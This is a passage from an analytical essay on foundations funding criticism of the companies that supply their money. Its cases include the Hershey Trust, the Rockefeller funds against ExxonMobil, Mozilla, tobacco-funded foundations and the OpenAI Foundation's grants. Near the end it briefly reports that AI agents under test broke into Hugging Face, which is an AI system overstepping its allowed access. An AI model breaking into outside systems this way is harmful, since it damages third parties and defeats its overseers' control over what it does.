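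Those figures count a higher share price as a benefit to society, but some of the increase may have reflected savings a buyer would have made by laying off workers. It may also have reflected the chance that a buyer would pay too much, as Klick and Sitkoff acknowledge. The estimate of what the school lost is more convincing. At the end of 2007 the whole company was worth $8.9 billion, well below Wrigley's offer, although its value had grown to about $35 billion by late November 2026.

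Fisher's job was to protect the charity, but his case relied mainly on the company's jobs and the town's economy. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* accepts that a trustee could reasonably have voted either way and notes that Milton Hershey had considered selling more than once. It is much more critical of Fisher and the courts, arguing that they reversed basic principles of trust law.

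The workers' protection did not last long either. In 2007 the company announced layoffs, plant closures in the United States and a new factory in Mexico.

The people who stopped the sale lived near one another, voted in Pennsylvania and could see exactly what they might lose. They were the sort of group Olson would expect to organise. Fisher spoke for "the public", but he didn't need votes from the children who worked on cocoa farms in West Africa. A foundation that tried to sell its company to fund critics more freely might face similar opposition from the company's workers and the politicians who represent them.

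### Who supervises the trustees

Fisher also settled with the trustees in 2002 over accusations of conflicts of interest, which led to changes in the board's membership. A later attorney general, Kathleen Kane, ended a two-year investigation of the trust company in 2013. Her office and the trust company agreed on a finding of no wrongdoing, but she required reforms. LeRoy Zimmerman, who chaired the trust company until the end of 2011, had been attorney general in the 1980s.

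Few other people can challenge the trustees. The school's alumni association, which had made the accusations of conflicts of interest, sued the trustees, but Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2006 that it had no right to do so. Capital Research Center, a conservative group that studies charities, quotes the court as saying that the deed did not provide for a "shadow board" of graduates.

### What campaigners asked about cocoa

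Hershey's profits support poor children in Pennsylvania but come partly from cocoa that other poor children may have harvested. Campaigners have used this contrast to pressure the company and the Trust.

In April 2012 a group of natural-food grocers wrote to the company's board. Their letter, PCC Natural Markets' *Slave labor in West Africa cocoa industry* (2012), cites a US State Department estimate that more than 109,000 children worked in Côte d'Ivoire's cocoa industry under the worst forms of child labour. It ends by appealing to Hershey's "legacy of caring for disadvantaged children". A campaigner quoted in the International Labor Rights Forum's *Coalition hits Hershey with questions about ethically sourced cocoa products* also invoked the Hersheys' charitable trust, and pointed out that Mars and Ferrero had promised to buy only ethically sourced cocoa by 2020.

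Five human rights, consumer and health groups also appealed directly to the Trust and to John Bilbrey, then the company's chief executive, to end practices that harmed children, according to International Labor Rights Forum's *Hershey's Transgressions Mount on World Day Against Child Labor*. They wanted the company to change its social responsibility programmes, including by acting on child labour in cocoa, and objected to how the Milton Hershey School treated its students.

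A limited search of public sources on cocoa labour found no reply from the Trust and no grant by the Trust or the school for independent work on the subject. The search did not cover sugar and children's health, or conditions in the company's factories.

The Hershey Company says that in 2025 its programme in Côte d'Ivoire was reaching more than 5,000 farmers with cash payments, and that it funded 17 primary schools in cocoa-growing communities. These programmes may help many families, and the Trust's three directors may have pressed for them in private. But the company controls the programmes, so they cannot replace an independent investigator.

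### The deed or the shares

The deed alone explains why the Trust would not fund such an investigator. If the trustees gave $1 million to a labour group to inspect cocoa farms, they would be spending the school's money on something the deed prohibits, and the attorney general could sue them. The 2002 sale would not have changed this, because the proceeds would still have belonged to the school.

Courts can sometimes change a charity's purpose. Klick and Sitkoff note that newer trust codes allow this when a charity has much more money than its purpose needs, and the Trust looks like a strong candidate. But a judge would probably choose something close to the original purpose, such as educating more poor children, rather than grants to the chocolate industry's critics.

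The deed leaves a little room for research that could hurt the company. It requires the school to give its pupils "plain, wholesome food", so the trustees could plausibly pay for a study of how sweets affect those pupils' health.

The Trust's dependence on Hershey shares is a weaker explanation. Its reported holdings of US-listed securities were worth $11.8 billion at the end of March 2026, almost all of it in Hershey stock, according to Blarkad's *HERSHEY TRUST CO* (2026). A 1% fall in their value would have meant a paper loss of about $118 million. But the school relies mainly on the Trust's income, and Hershey dividends provided $60 million of the Trust's $140 million in interest and dividends in 2005. If paying more for cocoa had cut those dividends by a tenth, the Trust would have lost $6 million, or about 4% of its interest and dividends.

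Fear of losing dividends has still influenced the company's managers. After the Second World War, Milton Hershey's successor worried so much about how cocoa prices might affect the Trust that he rationed chocolate and built silos to store a huge reserve of beans instead of expanding production. Managers with the same fear might resist paying more for cocoa even if the school could easily afford it.

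Neither the deed nor the dividends would have stopped the trustees from answering the campaigners. They could also have voted for directors who would buy cocoa more carefully. Under trust law they are expected to use their votes for the school's benefit, but they could argue that a company with well-paid farmers and no child labour is a safer long-term investment.

### Control without freedom to spend

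The Hershey Trust had ample money of its own but could spend it only on the school. It firmly controls the company's board, and in 2007 it replaced several directors after a disappointing period. But it could not sell the company in 2002, so an owner may find it hard to give up control even when other shareholders cannot threaten that control.

The Trust has made no known grant that could have cost the company money, so its grants don't show how the trustees respond to pressure. The closest evidence is the attempted sale, which the chief executive, Lenny, publicly opposed. The attempt lasted less than eight weeks, and all seven trustees who voted to continue it soon lost their seats. Lenny's opposition alone might not have stopped them, but the town, the attorney general and a court were also on his side.

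## Funders that campaigned against companies tied to their money

Some charities have attacked the companies their money came from. The two clearest examples are a Rockefeller fund that campaigned against ExxonMobil and an anti-smoking foundation that cigarette makers were required to fund. Neither controlled the companies or had much to lose if its campaign hurt them. By contrast, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and the Hershey Trust control their companies, and neither is known to have paid anyone to challenge its company's conduct. Charities that depended on their own company's profits mostly supported causes that also suited the business.

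### The Rockefellers and ExxonMobil

John D. Rockefeller founded Standard Oil in 1870, and ExxonMobil is its largest descendant. His heirs set up the Rockefeller Family Fund, a public charity that had about $130 million in 2016, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Another Rockefeller Fund Divests from Fossil Fuels*. The fund owned some ExxonMobil shares but far too few to influence the company.

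Some of the family first tried to change Exxon as shareholders. In 2008 Neva Rockefeller Goodwin, a great-granddaughter of the founder, co-sponsored a resolution asking the company to study the risks it faced from climate change. The resolution failed. By her account, her talks with Exxon achieved only the end of a series of newspaper advertisements. She later sold her shares and gave the $400,000 proceeds to the Fund's environmental programme, according to *Why Exxon hates the Rockefellers, its founding family* (Joselow, 2021).

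In 2015, the Fund gave $200,000 to Columbia University's journalism school, where a team of reporters investigated what Exxon and other oil companies had known about climate science, and when. David Kaiser and Lee Wasserman, who led the Fund, wrote in The New York Review of Books that they suspected a company as sophisticated as Exxon needed accurate climate science for its own planning, even while it funded people who denied that science. They hoped proof of this would build support for climate policy.

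The reporters found what the Fund had hoped for. In 1977 an Exxon scientist told the company's top managers that scientists overwhelmingly blamed fossil fuels for the rise in carbon dioxide. In 1988 a public affairs manager drafted a new position for the company, to emphasise the uncertainty. The Los Angeles Times published the Columbia team's work in late 2015.

The website InsideClimate News published similar findings at about the same time. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund, a separate family foundation, had given the site $200,000 that year. Joselow writes that this grant paid for the investigation, but Kaiser and Wasserman write that they did not know the site was working on the subject. If they are right, much of the story would have come out without the Columbia grant, though the findings were harder to dismiss because two teams reported them.

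The Fund then went beyond research and told state attorneys general it was concerned that Exxon had hidden climate risks from investors, as the Fund's leaders acknowledged in a second essay in The New York Review of Books. From 2015 to 2019, the Rockefellers' charities gave more than $3 million to groups that supported climate lawsuits against oil companies, according to Joselow. Over $1 million of it went to the campaign group 350.org. Another $175,000 went from the Fund to EarthRights International, which helped Boulder and two other Colorado communities sue Exxon and the oil company Suncor in 2018.

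This money paid for research, campaigning and litigation, and some of the work named Exxon. But the Fund does not quite meet the definition of a funder of adverse advocacy, because it neither controlled Exxon nor owned much of it. Its position was closer to the Ford Foundation's than to the OpenAI Foundation's.

### How Exxon fought back

Exxon first complained to Columbia University. In a letter to its president on 20 November 2015, copied to the trustees, the company said that a journalism professor and her team might have broken university rules. Exxon's foundation had given Columbia more than $200,000 the year before, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists. The journalism school's dean, Steve Coll, defended the reporters (Folkenflik, 2015, *ExxonMobil, Columbia University Clash Over Student Journalists' Reports*).

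In March 2016 the Fund announced that it would sell its fossil fuel investments, starting with Exxon. Its statement, reprinted in Nonprofit Quarterly (2016), acknowledged the family's long and profitable history in oil and accused Exxon of "morally reprehensible conduct". Exxon replied that the Fund had paid for "inaccurate and deliberately misleading stories", and a spokesman referred to a conspiracy. Wasserman told Fortune (2016) that the Fund had supported journalism about the whole industry and had not targeted any one company. That is true of the Columbia grant as he and Kaiser describe it, but it is harder to accept as a description of the Fund's work after 2015.

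Two months later, Lamar Smith, a Texas Republican who chaired the House science committee, opened an investigation into the state inquiries, according to the physics association AIP. He demanded correspondence from eight organisations, including both Rockefeller funds, and sent subpoenas when they refused. Kaiser and Wasserman point out that Smith had received more campaign money from oil and gas than from any other industry, though this doesn't show that Exxon asked him to act. Exxon sued to block subpoenas from Massachusetts and the US Virgin Islands, and the Virgin Islands withdrew theirs.

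The Rockefellers' charities kept funding campaigners and litigators through at least 2019, although Exxon had complained in November 2015. Exxon couldn't stop the funding because the Fund didn't depend on Exxon for income.

The Fund also had very little to lose as an investor. If Exxon shares had made up 1% of its $130 million and its campaign had reduced Exxon's value by 10%, the Fund would have lost $130,000, less than it gave Columbia. It made that grant before it sold its Exxon shares, so it didn't need to divest to do the work. Selling mainly ended the embarrassment of profiting from a company it had condemned.

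### What the campaign has achieved

Exxon has won some of the resulting court cases. New York's $1.6 billion fraud suit failed in 2019, and in September 2025 judges dismissed a suit by the city of Charleston and another in Puerto Rico, according to the newsletter article *Paul Weiss Steps Back from Key Exxon Climate Battles Amid Firm Turmoil* (esguniversity, 2026). But Connecticut's suit survived an attempt to dismiss it, and Honolulu's moved closer to trial. In Massachusetts, the attorney general has filed internal company documents that were not public before, according to *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil* (Kusnetz, 2026). Kusnetz writes for Inside Climate News, which received Rockefeller money in 2015.

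The Boulder case has gone furthest. The US Supreme Court heard arguments on 5 October 2026, as reported in CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit* (2026). The oil companies say federal law prevents cities from bringing such claims. A broad ruling for them could weaken more than two dozen similar suits, while a 4–4 tie would let Boulder's suit continue, according to Aspen Public Radio's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (2026). The court was not expected to rule for several months.

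None of these suits has yet produced damages, and FTI Consulting, which works for Exxon, argues that the Rockefellers have wasted their money on lawsuits that will do "absolutely nothing to address climate change". FTI may be right about the climate, but a few million dollars in grants helped start a dispute that has occupied Exxon's lawyers for more than a decade. A small foundation can therefore afford advocacy that is a serious nuisance to a very large company.

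### Mozilla and its largest customer

The Mozilla Foundation owns all of the Mozilla Corporation, which makes the Firefox web browser. The Foundation says its businesses generate money for its nonprofit purposes, which include advocacy (Mozilla, 2025). Mozilla reports that in 2023 the Foundation received $18.6 million in royalties from the Corporation and other Mozilla entities, and $7.8 million in donations and grants.

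Most of the Corporation's income in turn comes from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox. The Corporation's finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, testified in 2025 that Firefox brought in about 90% of its revenue and that about 85% of that came from Google, which works out to about three quarters of the Corporation's revenue. If the share was similar in 2023, Google indirectly supplied about half of the Foundation's money. Relying on one company "has never been a wise business decision", according to gHacks' *Firefox-maker Mozilla's boosted revenue significantly in 2023* (2024).

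The Mozilla Foundation has criticised Google anyway. In 2021 it published a study in which more than 37,000 volunteers installed a browser extension for reporting YouTube videos they regretted watching. YouTube's algorithm had recommended 71% of the videos they reported. Google, which owns YouTube, disputed this account and said it had already changed its recommendations, but it continued to pay Mozilla.

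Google had reasons to keep paying, whatever it thought of the study. It earns advertising money from Firefox users' searches. Competition authorities were also investigating Google, and the collapse of an independent browser would have helped their case. Google was the Foundation's main source of income, but it would have harmed itself by retaliating, so the Foundation was safer than it looks from its accounts.

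The study also did not threaten the payments. Even if YouTube had changed every recommendation in response, Firefox would still have sent its users' searches to Google. Mozilla's other campaigns carry even less risk for the Corporation. Firefox attracts people who worry about privacy, so a privacy law that hurts Google may bring Firefox new users. A competition rule that makes phone companies offer a choice of browsers may do the same.

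Mozilla opposed one competition remedy against Google that could have cost the Mozilla Corporation most of its revenue. After a federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, the US Department of Justice asked him to stop Google from paying browser makers to make it their default search engine. Mozilla argued that this would hurt independent browsers more than it hurt Google. In September 2025 the judge allowed the payments to continue but banned exclusive contracts.

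Mozilla's argument may well have been correct, since people would have fewer browsers to choose from if Firefox failed. But Mozilla also took the position that protected its income on the one question where serving the public's interest in competition might have cost the Corporation most of its revenue. Similarly, an OpenAI Foundation that funded studies of chatbot harms could still oppose a law that halved OpenAI's sales, and could sincerely believe that the law was a mistake.

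The Mozilla Foundation fully owns the Mozilla Corporation, but that did not guarantee it a permanent team of campaigners. In November 2024 the Foundation laid off about 30% of its staff and closed its advocacy division. It said that advocacy would remain part of its other work, and there is no evidence that Google or the Corporation asked for the cuts.

### Patagonia's Holdfast Collective

Patagonia's founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family gave away the outdoor clothing company in September 2022 (Patagonia, 2025). The Patagonia Purpose Trust received 2% of the shares, which carry all the votes, and the Holdfast Collective received the other 98%, which carry none (Fortune, 2022). Holdfast manages the work of five nonprofit trusts. Strictly speaking, the trusts own all the non-voting stock and receive 97.65% of any dividend, according to what appears to be a tax filing on Siviq.

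All five trusts are 501(c)(4) organisations, which may lobby without limit, so Holdfast is legally much freer to oppose its company than the OpenAI Foundation is.

Patagonia estimated in 2022 that it would pay Holdfast around $100 million a year. But by about November 2025 it had transferred $180 million in total, according to FashionUnited's *Patagonia publishes first impact report*, or roughly $57 million a year. Holdfast made 690 grants and commitments worth more than $61 million in its first year, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025).

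Patagonia's money helped finance a $60 million agreement that ended plans for a titanium mine near the Okefenokee Swamp in Georgia (Gelles, 2025, *Patagonia's idea of a global investment*). The mining company agreed to the deal, and Patagonia lost no business. Customers who buy its jackets partly because of its environmental reputation may even have liked Patagonia more.

A harder test would be a grant to campaigners for a tax on new polyester, which Patagonia uses in many of its clothes. The tax would raise Patagonia's costs, though it might also give the company an advantage over rivals that use less recycled material. Holdfast's record includes no prominent grant of this kind. Patagonia does publish criticism of itself, and its first full impact report covered failures as well as progress. But the company chose what went into that report, so publishing it is no substitute for paying an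 outsider to investigate.

The arrangement also gives the company ways to discourage such a grant. Holdfast receives only the profits that Patagonia does not reinvest, and it has no vote on the amount. If the company's directors objected to a campaign, they could open more shops and pay a smaller dividend. The Chouinards elect and oversee those directors through the Purpose Trust and also guide Holdfast's giving, according to another article in Fortune (2022). They would therefore hear the company's objections before Holdfast made the grant. This may explain why there is no known dispute between the two bodies, but the simpler explanation is that both want to protect nature.

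### The Wellcome Trust sells its drug company

A foundation can end its dependence on a company by selling it. When the drug maker Henry Wellcome died in 1936, he left all the shares in his British company to a charitable trust for medical research. The Wellcome Trust was still the sole owner 50 years later.

The Trust sold about a quarter of the company on the stock market in 1986. The company soon became controversial because it charged about $8,000 a year in the United States for its drug AZT, the first approved treatment for HIV. Protesters disrupted the New York Stock Exchange in September 1989, and the company cut the price by 20% within days. The Trust still owned about three quarters of the shares, so funding those protesters would have worked against its own income.

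The Trust reduced its stake to about 40% in 1992, raising more than £2 billion. In 1995 it agreed to sell the rest to a rival, Glaxo, which bought the whole company for about £9 billion. The company's managers were unhappy and looked for another buyer, but could not stop the sale. Glaxo later closed the company's main British research laboratories and cut thousands of jobs.

The Hershey trustees attempted a similar sale seven years later, but the attorney general and a court stopped them. The Wellcome Trust had also sold in stages, and its company had a stock-market price years before the trust gave up control. Selling the whole company at once in 1986 might have met more resistance.

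The sale ended Wellcome's dependence on one company. Its endowment is now diversified and worth more than £35 billion, so its grants would hardly change if a study of drug prices cut the value of GSK, Glaxo's successor, by 10%. Yet Wellcome still mainly funds research and is not known for campaigns against drug companies. The sale removed a financial reason to refuse such campaigns, but Wellcome would fund them only if its trustees wanted to.

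### Two foundations paid for by tobacco companies

Neither of the two tobacco-funded foundations owned shares in the companies that funded it. The industry was required to fund one and chose to fund the other, so they illustrate the effects of compulsory and voluntary funding.

In November 1998 the four largest American cigarette makers settled lawsuits by 46 states. The settlement required them to pay for a new anti-smoking charity, the American Legacy Foundation, now called Truth Initiative. They had to provide $250 million over ten years for its general work and $1.45 billion over about five years for public education. Associations of state governors, attorneys general and legislators, not the companies, chose six of its 11 directors, and those six chose the other five.

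The foundation used the money to attack the industry on television and radio. In one early advertisement, young people piled up 1,200 body bags outside Philip Morris's headquarters to represent the people tobacco killed each day. In a radio advertisement, a man called Lorillard, another cigarette maker, and offered to sell it dog urine, explaining that urine contains urea, a chemical also found in cigarettes.

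Lorillard objected that this broke the settlement, which banned the foundation from using the money for any "personal attack" on, or "vilification" of, a company. The two sides sued each other in 2002. Delaware's Supreme Court ruled for the foundation in July 2006, holding that the advertisements might offend Lorillard but were not vilification or a personal attack in the ordinary sense of those words. The companies had to keep paying during the case, so Lorillard could not use its complaint to cut off the campaign's funding.

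The campaign appears to have reduced smoking. Farrelly and colleagues (2005), in the American Journal of Public Health, estimated that it caused about 22% of the fall in smoking among American school pupils between 1999 and 2002. The smoking rate fell from 25.3% to 18.0%, so the campaign's share was about 1.6 percentage points. Some of the researchers worked for the foundation, and cigarette prices also rose in those years. Even half that effect would have left the companies with many fewer future customers.

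Under an obscure condition in the settlement, the companies owed further payments for public education after 2003 only if they kept at least 99.05% of the cigarette market. They lost too much of it to smaller manufacturers, so those payments were no longer due. Lorillard could not have cut them off in anger over the advertisements, and their loss was unrelated to the campaign. The foundation had saved part of what it had received and has since relied largely on its investments.

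In September 2017, Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro outside the United States, voluntarily pledged $80 million a year for 12 years to a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The foundation's first president, Derek Yach, had helped create the world's tobacco control treaty while at the World Health Organization. The foundation said its rules kept the company out of its decisions.

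Most public health bodies refused to work with the foundation. The World Health Organization announced within weeks that it would not partner with the foundation and told governments not to either. The deans of 17 American and Canadian schools of public health refused its money. They worried that the foundation would improve the reputation of a company that still sold cigarettes, and that its research on alternatives would help sell the company's heated tobacco products. Legg and colleagues (2019) reported in The Lancet that the foundation spent more on communications than on research grants in 2018.

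The company later reduced its pledge to $35 million a year, starting in 2022. It made a last payment of $122.5 million in 2023 and ended the agreement. The foundation then took the name Global Action to End Smoking and said it would accept no more tobacco money. The final payment gave the foundation some of the security it had lacked at the start, but only after six years in which many of its natural partners had refused to deal with it.

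The American Legacy Foundation had a mission to discourage smoking, while the other body studied ways of replacing cigarettes with products that its donor also sold. They also differed in who chose their directors and in whether the companies could reduce their payments. Any of these differences might explain why only the first fought the industry. Still, a critic of OpenAI or Anthropic would recognise that even a sincere foundation may struggle to find respected grantees if its donor can change the amount it gives next year.

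### The cases compared

The table applies the four questions to each body. "Untested" means that there is no known complaint from the company about a particular grant.

| Body and company | Money of its own? | Control? | Paid for work that could cost the company? | Survived displeasure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockefeller Family Fund, ExxonMobil | Yes, in diversified investments | No | Yes: reporting, campaigns and litigation groups | Yes |
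| Mozilla Foundation, Mozilla Corporation | Partly; mostly royalties from its businesses | Yes | Only indirectly, by criticising Google | Google kept paying |
| Holdfast Collective, Patagonia | Dividends, if Patagonia pays them | No | None known | Untested |
| Wellcome Trust after 1995, Glaxo Wellcome | Yes, in diversified investments | No | None known | Untested |
| American Legacy Foundation, cigarette makers | Yes, from compulsory payments | No | Yes: national advertising | Yes, in court |
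| Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, Philip Morris International | Pledges that the company later cut | No | Little; its research also suited newer products | Untested |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation, Novo Nordisk | Yes, from dividends and other investments | Yes | Only research on prevention and rival treatments | Untested |
| Hershey Trust, The Hershey Company | Yes, but only for one school | Yes | None known | Untested |

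In both of the clear successes, the funder did not control the company. Control may make owners protective of their companies. The founders may also explain the pattern, since a founder who wants his company protected is more likely to give a foundation voting control. Or owners with voting control may have less need of campaigners.

The table cannot show how often such funding succeeds, because these cases are well known only because something notable happened in them. A board that quietly refuses to fund its company's critics leaves no public record, and we might never hear of a foundation that tried but gave up after the chief executive objected. The cases can show that a funder is able to survive a company's anger, and they offer some evidence about what helped it.

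### Which safeguards mattered

Of the safeguards for such campaigns, irrevocable funding has the strongest evidence. Lorillard had a grievance, a settlement clause that supported it and the means to sue, but the campaign continued because the company could not legally withhold its payments. Patagonia and Philip Morris International could both reduce their payments without giving a reason. Anthropic's board will have a similar choice about adding shares to the Public Benefit Fund.

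Diversified assets protected the Rockefeller Family Fund when it campaigned against Exxon. The company made no payments to the Fund that it could withhold, and a fall in its share price would barely have reduced the Fund's grants. Mozilla, by contrast, depended on one customer and opposed the court remedy that would have cut off that customer's payments.

Separate boards seem to help but are not enough. State officials' associations had no reason to protect Lorillard's sales, so the directors they chose could approve advertisements that a tobacco executive would have rejected. Philip Morris International also had no formal say over its foundation's board, but few critics were reassured while the company could still cut the foundation's funding. A separate board keeps a company's directors from blocking a grant, but the company can still influence grants if it supplies next year's budget.

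The wording of the agreement also affects whether a company has a veto. The ban on vilification did not give Lorillard one, because the company had to persuade a judge, but it did give Lorillard grounds for a dispute that lasted more than four years. If a grant from an AI developer's foundation required "fair" or "constructive" criticism, the developer could argue over each report. A requirement that researchers publish their data and correct factual errors would protect the company from false claims and give it much less to argue about.

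Legal costs are easier to overlook. Kaiser and Wasserman wrote that the Fund could bear its legal fees from the congressional investigation but that the same fees would be "crippling for many smaller organizations". The Fund was a $130 million charity, and the Columbia reporters had a university's backing. A parents' group with a $200,000 grant and three staff would have neither that much money nor an institution to support it. A foundation that wanted such a group to criticise a company worth more than $1 trillion might also have to promise to pay for its legal defence.

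## What the AI bodies have funded and done so far

The OpenAI Foundation has made several hundred grants since it received its OpenAI shares in October 2025. One went to a member of a coalition that has campaigned against OpenAI's plans for its nonprofit, but none is known to have funded a lawsuit against the company or support for a law the company opposes. Anthropic has given $40 million to a group that campaigns for AI regulation, but the money came from the company, not from its trust or its benefit fund. OpenAI paused training and shelved a model in 2026, though it is unclear how much the Foundation's safety committee influenced either decision.

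### From $7.6 million to $1 billion

OpenAI's nonprofit granted $7.6 million in 2024. According to Observer, about a quarter of that went to two AI safety grants: $1 million to a fund at the Meridian Institute and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on controlling AI systems that outperform people.

The first grants after the recapitalization went to very different work. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) reports that OpenAI had promised $50 million to nonprofits in July 2025. In December the Foundation awarded $40.5 million of it to 208 organisations, an average of about $195,000 each. Their work includes training young people for technology jobs, supporting veterans' mental health and teaching people about AI, according to Bloomberg Law.

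In March 2026 the Foundation's chair, Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. The table lists the main announcements that followed. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) gives the amounts up to June, and *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes the September grants.

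| Announced | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | $100 million | Disease research, mainly on Alzheimer's |
| May 2026 | $250 million (initial commitment) | Jobs and the economy |
| June 2026 | More than $130 million (not yet final) | AI resilience |
| June 2026 | $9.5 million | Rest of the first community fund |
| September 2026 | More than $125 million | Scientific datasets for health research |
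| October 2026 | $50 million | Second community fund, 163 nonprofits |

These amounts add up to about $665 million. 凤凰网 reports that by early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in eight months and paid out several hundred million. At least a third of the approved money therefore seems to be for other projects. Counting approvals rather than payments, the Foundation met Taylor's target more than three months early.

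The earlier $25 billion commitment to health and AI resilience is much further from completion. In June the Foundation said only that it would invest the money "in the years ahead". If it kept approving $1.5 billion a year, meeting the commitment would take about 17 years, and longer in practice because grants for jobs and community groups don't count towards it.

### A grant to a critic

PICO California, a network of religious and community groups, belongs to Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations that formed when OpenAI was considering ending its nonprofit's control of the company. In December 2025 the OpenAI Foundation chose PICO for a $450,000 grant. PICO's director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the grant came with no limits on advocacy beyond the usual ones for charities. PICO planned to stay in the coalition.

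This is the closest the Foundation is known to have come to funding advocacy against OpenAI. PICO can spend the money as it likes, so it could pay an organiser to campaign for rules that OpenAI opposes. But McKellar said PICO would press for more grants from the Foundation, which would cost the company little. PICO's grant was only about 1% of the round, and the Foundation may have chosen PICO only because it is a community organisation in California.

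The second community fund has similarly loose terms. Its grants are unrestricted, and recipients may use any company's AI products or none, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). A legal aid office could therefore spend its grant on a competitor's product, such as Claude.

The fund's three priorities are community services, the arts and local journalism. The journalism money could be the most awkward for OpenAI, because a newsroom with an unrestricted grant can investigate a data centre that OpenAI uses or a local teenager's experience with ChatGPT. The Rockefeller Family Fund's campaign against Exxon also began with money for reporters, though that grant paid for an investigation of oil companies. The OpenAI Foundation describes its grants as helping newsrooms explore AI, for example by making public records easier to search.

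None of the three priorities covers labour organising, consumer lawsuits or scrutiny of AI companies, and the larger programmes don't obviously cover them either. Taylor wrote that the Foundation had consulted unions about its work on jobs, but a union that wanted to limit how employers use ChatGPT would also need money. Some of the roughly 370 grants in the two main community rounds may have gone to a few more critics. Confirming this would mean checking what each recipient does, since a housing charity may also lobby for AI rules.

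### Who pays to test OpenAI's models

Research that could hurt OpenAI is most likely to come from the AI resilience programme. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba lists its first four areas: engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effect on young people. He calls for independent institutions to evaluate models and for independent research on how AI affects children's learning and relationships. OpenAI could lose many subscriptions if that research found that ChatGPT made teenagers lonelier. In June, Zaremba did not name any recipients of the programme's first $130 million.

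Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, had worked there for more than a decade when he took over the programme in March 2026. He knows better than most grantmakers which tests would be informative, but he also has to decide whether to pay outsiders to look for faults in models his former colleagues built. Neither his article nor Taylor's announcement says how the Foundation would handle that conflict of interest, or whether he still owns OpenAI stock.

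Taylor named two other programme heads in March. Anna Makanju, who leads the work with civil society, was a vice president at OpenAI. Jacob Trefethen, who runs the health programme, came from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. His programme is the least likely of the three to produce bad news for OpenAI.

The word "resilience" may also limit what the programme funds. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, thinks the word implies that AI's advance is inevitable. Zaremba told him that nobody can "align" fire or electricity and that "we need to be resilient to the outcomes". A grantmaker with this view will readily fund air filters that stop engineered viruses, but may see little point in a campaign to slow AI down.

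Zaremba credits building codes with making fire safer, and these codes force builders to pay for precautions that some would rather skip. By his reasoning, a broader resilience programme could fund people who want equivalent rules for AI companies.

OpenAI has separately funded research without choosing the recipients. In February 2026 it gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK government's AI Security Institute, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The institute selects the projects, which typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million, and OpenAI said its money would not influence the selection. The Foundation could do the same on a much larger scale by giving $130 million to an outside institute with its own reviewers, so that Zaremba would no longer have to judge research on his former employer.

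A much smaller OpenAI programme, which offered $2 million late in 2025 for research on AI's harms, got a worse reception. Some critics called it "grantwashing", because a small grant can give researchers a conflict of interest while leaving the largest risks unstudied. The objection has some force when many researchers compete for little money and hope to be funded again, but it would be weaker against a large grant that the funder could not take back.

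OpenAI has also given outside evaluators access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which the company published on 16 November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards. The company's rules for this work cover conflicts of interest, disputes and when the evaluators may publish. The idea seems to owe more to its rival Anthropic than to the Foundation. According to the news agency ANI, Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. These evaluators can see things that no university team could, but they need OpenAI's permission to return.

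OpenAI's best-known security failure of 2026 came in July, when agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the outside investigators, the nonprofit Redwood Research, runs on a $36 million grant from another funder, Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Redwood therefore did not need the OpenAI Foundation's approval to keep its staff.

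Even this funding may become less independent of the AI companies. Stan puts the next wave of it at $40 billion a year and says it depends on two stock-market listings. Anthropic has since listed. If donors with AI shares come to supply most of the money for outside scrutiny, a fall in those shares would reduce funding for many of the industry's critics at once.

### What critics of the Foundation want

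Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation in California, called the OpenAI Foundation's first $40.5 million "embarrassingly small". The OpenAI Foundation has since given much more, but $1 billion is only about 0.7% of the equity it held at the end of 2025.

Other critics argue that OpenAI's own forecasts require faster giving. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, notes that OpenAI has predicted it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. If that is right, a grant in 2035 will come too late to influence how companies build the most important systems, however much the shares have grown in value by then.

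The Foundation has sensible reasons to delay grants. If OpenAI's shares rose tenfold in six years, it could help ten times as many patients by waiting. It is also hard to spend billions well. Coefficient Giving first directed more than $1 billion in a year in 2025, after more than a decade of work. But both are better reasons to delay medical grants than to delay advocacy. A vaccine will be just as useful in 2032, but a campaign for safety tests has to happen before companies release a dangerous model. A campaign also costs far less than $1 billion, so the Foundation can fund one before it learns to give on that scale.

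A third group of critics cares more about who makes the decisions. Orson Aguilar, a leader of Eyes on OpenAI, asked whether the OpenAI Foundation was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Catherine Bracy, who runs the nonprofit TechEquity, called it "a glorified corporate social responsibility program", however much it spends. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation compares OpenAI with nonprofit health insurers in California that became businesses in the 1990s. The state made them preserve their charitable assets for the public, which created foundations, such as the California Endowment, with boards separate from the insurers.

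Bell's example shows what the Foundation would gain and lose by separating from the company. A health foundation with its own board can fund patients who are suing an insurer, but it can't appoint the insurer's directors. Eyes on OpenAI came together because its members didn't want the nonprofit to lose control of OpenAI.

The Foundation could meet both demands by giving, for example, $10 billion of ordinary shares to a separate foundation with no OpenAI directors. It would keep its power to appoint the company's board, which does not depend on those shares. The coalition's stated plan in January 2026 was more modest, to press the Foundation to diversify its assets in case AI valuations collapsed.

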